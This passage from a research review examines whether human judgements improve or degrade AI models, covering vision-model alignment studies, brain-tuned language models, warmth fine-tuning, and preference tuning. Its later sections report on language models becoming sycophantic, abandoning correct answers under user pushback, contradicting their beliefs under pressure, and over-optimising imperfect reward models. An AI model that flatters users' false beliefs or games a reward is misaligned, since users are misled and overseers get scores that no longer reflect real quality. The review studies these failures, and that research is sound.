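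Linsley and colleagues trained whole networks on human data in 2023. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a term to the training objective that penalises a network for relying on different parts of a picture from those that people marked as important. Six networks trained this way on ImageNet predicted responses in inferotemporal (IT) cortex significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, and the paper reports that they avoided the trade-off between accuracy and predicting IT responses. The tests did not include copies trained by the same recipe without people's markings, so they do not isolate the effect of the human data. They do show that the trade-off was not a fixed limit. Experiments that tune vision models on human similarity judgements test the effect on ability more directly.

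Researchers who compare finished networks can also misidentify the cause of a difference. In an earlier study of how people judge gloss, researchers found that a generative network matched human judgements better than a discriminative one, and they counted this in favour of generative training. When Chang Ortega and colleagues held the architecture fixed, purely discriminative training did better than purely generative training. Researchers could make the same kind of mistake when comparing a released language model with its base model.

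The closest parallel in language is with reading times, where models' fit to human data also often peaks early in training and then declines. Preference tuning is a weaker parallel, because the answer people prefer is often also the accurate one. An image classifier, by contrast, learns to discard differences that people can see, and low-level perceptual tests measure sensitivity to exactly those differences.

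## The view that human judgements make models better

The third view is that human judgements can improve a model's abilities because they carry information missing from its original training. The best evidence comes from training vision models on human similarity judgements and then testing them on ordinary visual tasks. Scores often rose, though not on every task and not always because of the human data. There is less evidence about language models, and much of it concerns how pleasant or useful they are to talk to.

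### What ordinary training leaves open

A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs must distinguish tabby cats from other kinds of cat and from raccoons. But Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) that nothing in the training objective directly encourages the network to place tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on captioned pictures has a similar gap. Once a group of pictures is far enough from all the others, its exact position hardly affects the loss.

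Networks learn some of this wider organisation without human judgements, but imperfectly. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A person who says that a lizard belongs with a dog rather than a fern supplies the missing relation. A network tuned on such judgements has a better chance of recognising a dog as an animal when its only example of an animal is a lizard.

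If this is right, human judgements should help most when a task depends on broad categories and has few labelled examples. They should help less with fine distinctions and in models that already represent the broad categories well. The conflict between predicting people and answering correctly also matters less here, because there is often no correct answer to which picture is the odd one out.

### Adding broad structure without losing detail

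The 2023 study tried this on networks whose own weights stayed fixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues added a linear transformation that turns each representation $x$ into $Wx+b$, and fitted it to odd-one-out choices from the THINGS collection, which holds 4.7 million responses about 1,854 pictures. Choosing the odd one out of pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$ amounts to choosing the most similar pair. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of pictures $a$ and $b$ after the transformation, the predicted probability that people choose that pair is

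$$p(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}.$$

Fitting maximizes the probability of the pairs that people chose. A "naive" version of the method adds only a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ (a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$). The researchers' version, gLocal, also protects the network's existing structure. The table gives results for a large version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

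| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category, average of six datasets | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Spotting pictures from outside a category (AUROC) | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The naive transformation made CLIP much more human-like but lowered its accuracy in learning from a few examples by 20 points. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that $W$ only stretches or shrinks each direction $j$ of the representation by a weight $w_j$. THINGS has one picture per object, and its sets of three are random, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories. A direction that separates breeds of dog doesn't help predict those choices. Its weight then affects only the penalty $\lambda w_j^2$, which is smallest at $w_j = 0$, so the transformation erases the difference between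 the breeds.

gLocal uses the penalty $\lambda(w_j-\bar w)^2$ instead, where $\bar w$ is the average weight. A direction that people's choices say nothing about now keeps an ordinary weight. The full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\|W-\bar w I\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}$ is the error in predicting people's choices and $I$ is the identity matrix. The local term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ compares each ImageNet picture's similarities to all the others before and after the transformation, and penalises changes, above all among close neighbours. The naive transformation preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2% of pictures, and gLocal preserved 76.3%. The new penalty without the local term preserved 73.7%, so it provided most of the protection.

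The gains were largely on tests of broad categories, as the argument predicts. On Entity-13, which has 13 broad categories and tests networks on subtypes missing from the training examples, CLIP's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the two most fine-grained datasets, two other CLIP networks lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on tests of broad categories but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those networks lack the concepts people use. A linear transformation can only change how much weight a network's existing concepts get, so the human data gave CLIP information about which distinctions matter.

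As a check, the researchers also fitted the transformation to false answers, which always marked a picture that people had not chosen as the odd one out. This either left performance unchanged or made it substantially worse. The human choices therefore mattered, although deliberately wrong answers are a harsher comparison than random ones.

### AligNet

The group's later project, AligNet, changes the weights of whole networks. *Nature* published the paper in November 2025. The method has three steps:

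1. **Fit a teacher to people.** The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on captioned pictures, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices, with the same kind of protective penalty as gLocal. The targets were probabilities that reflected how uncertain people were. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of about 67%.
2. **Spread its judgements over many pictures.** They sorted ImageNet's photographs into clusters by the teacher's representations. They then drew sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability that the teacher gave to each possible pair.
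3. **Train students to match.** They tuned other networks until the students' probabilities resembled the teacher's.

For a batch of $B$ sets of pictures, the students' training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_s\,\|\,q_s] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $p_s$ and $q_s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for set $s$. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ near their starting values $\theta_0$. The students had learned from category labels, captions or unlabelled pictures, and before tuning they agreed with people on 35 to 51% of the THINGS choices. Afterwards they agreed on 59 to 63%.

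The researchers tested ability by freezing each network and training a new linear classifier on its representations. The scores therefore measure how useful the representations are for a new task, not whether the network's original classifier would still work.

| Test | Result after AligNet tuning |
|---|---|
| One example per category, ten datasets | Better in 32 of 40 comparisons |
| BREEDS, new subtypes of familiar categories | Better for every model on all four datasets |
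| ImageNet-A, photographs that networks often get wrong | Up 5.6 points on average, 9.5 at most |
| ImageNet-C, blurred or noisy pictures | Up 1.8 points on average, slightly down for SigLIP models |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and sculptures | Up 1.4 points on average, slightly down for SigLIP models |

SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained less than SigLIP, and on the altered versions of ImageNet the tuning barely changed its performance or made it worse. That fits the idea that human judgements help a model in proportion to what it lacks. On the BAPPS patches, which test sensitivity to small distortions, most changes were tiny improvements, but the DINOv1 network got significantly worse at one of the two parts.

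The students learned from a larger network as well as from human choices, and the larger network alone can help. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a second set of students on the same teacher without first fitting it to human choices. These students made most of the same gains in one-example accuracy. Fitting the teacher improved accuracy further in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. The human data had a much larger effect on how human-like the students were. One classifier's agreement with people rose from 35% to 47% with the unfitted teacher and to 60% with the fitted one.

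The human data probably contributed more to the BREEDS results. SigLIP-So400m itself improved slightly on all four datasets when the researchers tuned it on judgements from its own fitted version. It had no larger network to learn from, so the human choices are the most obvious source of new information, though how the researchers grouped the pictures may also have helped.

The gains in ability also depended on the teacher. When the researchers tuned two of the networks directly on the THINGS choices, accuracy on ImageNet with one example per category fell below that of the untuned network in almost every setting they tried. The directly tuned networks also matched people less well than the AligNet versions did, which suggests they had overfit to the 1,854 pictures.

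### Judgements of appearance help with different tasks

The judgements in THINGS are about kinds of object, while those used in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) are about appearance. Its dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,000 sets of three computer-generated pictures, each made up of a reference and two variations. The pictures in a set show roughly the same thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, and the dataset includes only sets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

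The training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - y\,[d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)]\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations, $y$ is $1$ if people chose $x_1$ and $-1$ if they chose $x_0$, and $m = 0.05$. The loss reaches zero once the picture that people chose is closer to the reference by at least $m$. Sundaram and colleagues tuned five networks, and a combination of three of them, by adding a small number of trainable weights.

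| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
|---|---|
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Marking which object each part of a picture belongs to | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |

Several of these comparisons score the same model on the same dataset in different ways, so they are not independent. Some of the gains are still large. CLIP's first choice in the garment test was right 4.6% of the time before tuning and 8.6% afterwards. Counting may have improved because many NIGHTS sets contain pictures with different numbers of objects.

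Performance did not improve on most standard classification tests, and it often fell on photographs of natural things. Sundaram and colleagues name datasets of flowers and pet breeds as examples on their project page. They suggest that the tuning makes it harder to distinguish categories that look alike. Someone comparing flowers by appearance would judge two similar-looking ones to be close even if they belonged to different species.

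The researchers tested whether any extra training would have had the same effect by tuning networks in the same way on equal numbers of examples from three other sources. Training on NIGHTS helped counting and garment search the most. BAPPS made little difference, and neither did ImageNet pictures grouped by category, which involve no similarity judgements. THINGS made performance worse. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. But the NIGHTS pictures also differ from the others, so this comparison can't separate the effect of people's choices from the effect of the pictures. Tuning on NIGHTS with the choices shuffled would separate the two.

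DINOv2, one of the AligNet students, became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds from one example per breed, whereas tuning on NIGHTS often lowered scores on pet breeds. The methods differ in several ways, including AligNet's larger teacher, but a plausible reason is that AligNet's judgements are about kinds of object, which helps models learn categories, while those in NIGHTS are about appearance, which helps with tasks that depend on it. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that human-aligned models also help to work out what a person is looking at from their brain activity.

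### Brain recordings and human-like conversation

No comparable study has given a language model broad gains of this kind from human similarity judgements. The nearest equivalent uses brain recordings. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, took functional MRI scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme, and used them to tune three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their loss was

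$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}},$$

in which the first part preserves the model's skill at predicting text. They made three versions of each model:

- The brain-misaligned version learned representations from which it is hard to predict the scans. An added layer learned to predict them while the model's own weights changed in whatever direction made this harder.
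- The control version had the same training, but with the scans in shuffled order, so they no longer matched the text.
- The brain-tuned version learned representations from which the scans are easier to predict.

Merlin and Toneva then trained small classifiers on each version's representations, using more than 200 datasets that cover grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. They counted a win only when one version was significantly better than another. Overall, the control versions beat the misaligned ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter scans ($p = 0.055$), and inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories.

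This part of the experiment has a good control, but it does not show that a model would benefit from becoming more brain-like than it already is. Information about a word's meaning helps to predict both brain activity and the answers to language tests, so deleting whatever predicts the brain scans will probably also damage the model's language skills.

The brain-tuned versions test that directly. They beat the control versions in every setting, but the control versions had been trained to remove information, which may have done some damage even with shuffled scans. A better comparison would be a model tuned towards shuffled scans. The brain-tuned versions did better than the untuned models in most settings and worse in some. Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences. The results are encouraging for this view, and they contrast with those for GPT-2 tuned on reading times, which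 did slightly worse on language tests. However, those tests scored the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to words and sentences, while Merlin and Toneva's scored what a classifier could extract from the representations.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tuned models to sound more human in conversation. They started from transcripts of 557 Turing-test games, in which a judge chats with a person and an AI system and has to say which is which. GPT-5 listed features that seemed to distinguish the human side, and the researchers reduced these to 16 traits. They then used a regression to weight each trait by how well it separated people from AI. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight, followed by small typing errors and informal grammar. GPT-5 scored 12,600 invented doctor-patient conversations on these traits. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models on 7,175 pairs,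 treating the higher-scoring conversation in each pair as the preferred one.

In 326 comparisons by 69 people, the tuned Qwen2.5 14B won 62% of the time (counting ties and weak preferences as partial wins), compared with 54% for the untuned version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Hasan and colleagues state that the tuning did not affect the models' "overall performance", but they tested only emotional abilities, using the benchmarks EmoBench and EQBench3. They did not test mathematics, programming or factual knowledge, and they acknowledge that broader tests might reveal trade-offs.

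| Model | EQBench3 before | EQBench3 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.70 | 27.00 | +4.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.65 | 46.75 | +13.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.75 | 49.00 | +8.25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.65 | 52.25 | −2.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.70 | 58.45 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.75 | 56.65 | −2.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.20 | 62.65 | −0.55 |

Even on this benchmark, the three smallest models improved and the four largest declined a little. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the declines may be due to chance. HAL is reasonable evidence that a model can sound more human without losing much emotional skill, but it provides almost no evidence about other abilities.

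### The argument for a negative alignment tax

The most popular argument for this view concerns ordinary chat assistants. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, proposes that some alignment methods make a system more capable than it would otherwise be, so the tax is negative. Its main example is RLHF. It argues that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that even companies with little interest in safety adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. It also cites Anthropic's report that RLHF improved its larger models. The essay accepts that developers would still face trade-offs, but argues that a good method can give more capability at every level of alignment.

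One reader objected in the comments that RLHF improves performance "by the metric of what people prefer", and that raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. This reader expected capability to stay the same or rise if raters judged only helpfulness, in which case the part of RLHF that makes a model safer still has a capability cost. Another argued that alignment should be compared with other uses of the same money, and that it has a cost even when it helps if a company could gain more capability by spending the money elsewhere. The essay's writers replied that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than refusals, and that an alignment method might sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a capability.

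Much of this dispute depends on what "capable" means. Suppose a base model can work out the answers to 80% of a user's questions but presents only half of those answers in usable form, so the user gets usable answers to 40% of the questions. After tuning, the model can work out only 78% but presents 95% of those in usable form, which raises the user's share to about 74%. Both sides can claim to be right, because the model has lost a little ability but become far more useful.

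RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams, which don't require a well-written answer, so the large increase in usefulness from RLHF probably did not come from greater knowledge. But these exams may miss some real improvements. For instance, a base model rarely carries out a long series of instructions, and it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or just doesn't use it.

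Anyone making this argument also has to separate gains from human ratings from gains from the rest of post-training. InstructGPT, for example, beat GPT-3 at judging whether one statement follows from another, but most of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before the preference stage. People wrote many of those answers, so the gain may still come partly from human data, but little of it comes from human preferences.

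The essay's other main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The essay credits o1's gains in both ability and safety to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but offers no comparison with a version rewarded only for final answers. More importantly, a reward for correct reasoning can be based on a program that checks the reasoning instead of on anyone's preferences. Such training can make a model both more capable and less human-like, which would fit the finding by Binz and colleagues that reasoning models are worse than their base models at predicting people.

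Human ratings are most valuable for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary leaves out something important. People's opinion is close to being the standard for these qualities, so a model that raters prefer is better at the task. On factual questions, however, people can prefer a wrong answer. To find out whether the ratings improve factual or mathematical ability, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same prompts, some copies with real ratings, some with shuffled ratings and some with a computer-checked reward, and score them all on questions with known answers.

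## Whether the human judgements or the fine-tuning cause the loss

A model that scores lower after training on human preferences may have learned something harmful from those preferences. It may also have forgotten some of its earlier training, as it would after any narrow fine-tuning. Developers need better raters or a different reward if the judgements are at fault, but if the fine-tuning is at fault, they can keep the judgements and change how they train.

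The most direct recent dispute is about warmth, which people may reward in an assistant. One group found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate, and another replied that the training data caused the loss regardless of its tone. Neither group trained its main models on people's ratings, so their dispute is about warmth rather than the ratings themselves. Other research examines how ratings can cause a model to learn the wrong behaviour.

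### What control tuning can separate

Comparing the model with a control tuned without human judgements accounts for the damage that any fine-tuning would do, but the result depends on what replaces the human signal. Shuffled preference labels are an obvious choice, but they make each pair of responses as likely to push the model one way as the other, so the updates largely cancel and the weights may move much less than they would with real labels. If the control model keeps its abilities, tuning on people's preferences may have caused the loss, or the control may simply have changed less. A fairer control would use labels that follow a consistent but irrelevant rule, and researchers would compare the two models at the same KL divergence from their starting point.

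Researchers also have to test the control model for the loss they want to explain. Kiegeland and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on random reading times as a control, but did not report testing it for such a loss. A good control shows that the signal caused a loss, but not which part of the signal did. For example, warm answers may differ from neutral ones in length, vocabulary and how often they contradict the user.

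### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 model responses in 1,617 ShareGPT conversations to sound like a close and supportive friend, without changing the facts. They then trained the models on the rewritten responses for two passes, using SFT. The resulting models were warmer according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

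The models gave free-form answers to 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and to 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, average error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points presumably describes particular models and conditions, since all these averages are lower.

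The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user wrote besides the question. The figures below come from several regressions, whose estimates of the gap on plain questions range from 6.8 to 7.4 points.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
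| Question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The gap between the models was 11 points, but most of it also appeared on plain questions, so the false belief added only about four points.

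Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The other four models evidently kept most of their knowledge but used it less accurately in conversation, which does not look like ordinary forgetting. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

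In the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included cold versions of only two models and reported a significant difference in around 90% of conditions.

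According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o introduced factual errors in the first rewriting, the cold responses probably contained many of them too, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The control was less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version became unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate.

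The team also used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy often fell with the prompt also, though less consistently than after training. When users stated a false belief, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. Forgetting cannot explain these losses, because a prompt does not change a model's weights.

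The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a warm style can lower accuracy. It is weaker evidence that human judgements lower it, because GPT-4o wrote the training responses and no one's preferences shaped them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, or that warmth and honesty often conflict in human-written text, but they did not test either idea.

### The same conversations without the warmth

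Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison also needs a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone, because cold responses are not neutral. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of it. One kept the original responses, and another used the warm prompt from the earlier study. The third, "adaptive" version matched the tone to the request: direct for factual questions, firm for doubtful claims, professional for medical or legal matters and warm for emotional ones.

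They tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, after training on the original responses and after training on the warm ones. MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe.

| Test | Llama 3.1, original | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
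|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the first three tests, which the two studies share, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original responses and 5.9 with the warm ones. Warmth therefore did no extra harm on average. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions.

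Some of these results are hard to interpret. Llama and Qwen each lost four more points on TriviaQA when tuned on the warm responses than when tuned on the originals. The difference could be due to warmth, to chance on a test of 500 questions, or to the scoring, which requires an exact match. The GSM8K scores seem to depend heavily on the system prompt. Before any tuning, Llama solved 39% of the problems with a minimal prompt and 65% with the warm one. The rewriting may also have changed more than the warmth of the responses. If it made them clearer or more accurate, that could have hidden some of the harm from warmth.

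Shi and colleagues then tried training data closer to the tests. They took 4,803 examples from ten sources, including the training portions of GSM8K and MedQA, and had GPT-4o write either uniformly warm responses or responses in a tone suited to each source. Both versions lowered scores much less than the ShareGPT data did. With uniformly warm responses, Llama lost one point on GSM8K and none on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

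This fits their explanation, but the new data differed in quantity as well as content. Training used each example once, in batches of 32, so the new set took about 150 updates instead of about 500. Less training might by itself have caused less forgetting. The experiment also had no version with a neutral tone, so it can't show what warmth contributed.

According to the abstract, matched data with adaptive tone improved both empathy and reliability, but the detailed results are more mixed. The share of questions on which a model resisted the user's stated opinion rose for all three models, but only from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama and by less for the others. Empathy scores on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, rose for Llama and DeepSeek but fell for Qwen. MedQA scores fell by 2 to 4 points, and TruthfulQA scores fell for two models and did not change for the third.

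Tone did seem to matter for honesty. The table gives the percentage of MASK items on which each model was honest.

| Model | Before tuning | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50 | 42 | 70 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 57 | 72 | 55 | 62 |

Uniform warmth gave a lower score than adaptive tone in all six comparisons. But on the ShareGPT conversations, warm responses left all three models more honest than the original responses did. The adaptive versions may therefore have done well because they contained firm corrections, not because they were less warm. MASK has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

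### Why both controls could be right

Only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both studies. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, it was the only model that lost general ability, but they did not train a cold version of it. The cold control therefore covers only larger models and the neutral control only small ones. Fine-tuning of any kind might cause most of the harm in small models, while the effect of warmth might be easier to see in larger models, which are less easily damaged.

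The studies also differed in their training and tests. Shi and colleagues used over four times as much data as the earlier study, counting each pass through it, and twice the learning rate. Most of their tests asked for a letter, a number or a short answer. A model that softens a correction to spare a user's feelings may still pick the right letter, so these tests could miss the behaviour the earlier study found in free-text answers.

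Each study leaves a different question open. The cold control shows that the larger models could learn from these conversations without becoming less accurate. But a cold style may itself encourage accuracy, as it seems to have done for Llama 70B, so the difference between warm and cold models may overstate the harm from warmth. The neutral control shows that ordinary conversations can damage small models about as much as warm ones do, but that doesn't explain why a warm system prompt reduces accuracy without any training. Training large and small models on warm, cold and neutral rewrites by the same writer, then testing them in both formats, would settle much of this.

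Some evidence suggests that developers can separate warmth from its side effects. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made every model tested both warmer and safer, though their MMLU scores still fell modestly. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 7B more empathetic. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and its mathematics score did not change, but it lost about 6 points on both TriviaQA and MASK. The experiment was a single run with no control, and the reward came from another model rather than from people.

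### How raters' preferences can reward mistakes

The argument that the judgements themselves cause the loss starts with a bias in what raters prefer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how preference tuning can increase such a bias.

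Take prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if a response agrees with the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it. For the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, the change in how often the model agrees is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and both the covariance and the expectation on the right are over the reference model's responses. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with exceptional scores can be enough.

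Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a response that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly fitted reward model then scores agreement higher than correction by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.81} \approx 2.25$, so a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time now agrees 36% of the time. If 73% of raters prefer agreement, the model agrees 65% of the time after tuning.

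Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the reward model in this example already matches the raters exactly. However, tuning causes a smaller loss when the starting model is already confident of the facts. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before tuning would agree just 7% of the time after tuning with the stronger bias.

To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on prompts where correcting responses had the higher average.

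The bias is common but not universal, since the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment measured reward models rather than raters, and a reward model might favour agreement either because people do or because it can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the mistake, but they have not tested this.

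In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that blamed such changes on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Preferences can't be the only source of sycophancy, though, because some of it appears before preference tuning. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" moved a model's probabilities, separately from how strongly the model initially favoured its own answer. A model changes its answer only if the claim shifts its probabilities by more than that answer's initial lead, so a very confident model may rarely change its answer even if the claim affects its probabilities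 as much as it would a less confident model's.

Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Post-training mostly kept that ranking of sources and made the models more confident, multiplying the typical lead of their preferred answer by 2 to 20.

By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

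This behaviour appeared at the SFT stage, before any preference tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave way most often, and DPO then reduced the sycophancy. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy grew at every stage. Preference tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken sycophancy, depending on the recipe. The results do not entirely rule out human judgements as a cause, since the example responses used for SFT may contain the same habits that raters reward. But they show that a rise in sycophancy between a base model and its released version is not enough to establish that raters' judgements caused it. Most of the tests covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without first reasoning at length.

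### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Preference tuning could go wrong even if raters never made a mistake, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. As training pushes the language model towards higher scores, it produces more responses that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses levels off or falls. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

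Asking people to rate responses throughout training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a stand-in. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters, and its "gold" score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then tuned a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the result followed

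$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $R$ is the gain in true reward and $d$ measures how far the tuned model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$. The constant $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into them. The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

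Setting the derivative $a - b - b\ln d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The true reward is back where it started at $d = e^{a/b}$. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ as an illustration:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

Stopping at half the distance $d$ to the peak still gives over 80% of the possible gain. A slightly better reward model makes a large difference. For example, lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the maximum gain from 3.1 to 5.0. In the experiments, the same value of $a$ worked for reward models of every size, and larger reward models gave better results.

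Random error in the reward model can't explain the whole pattern. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the score would be a gain in true reward, so the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the reward model's errors must be worse for the kinds of response that heavy training produces.

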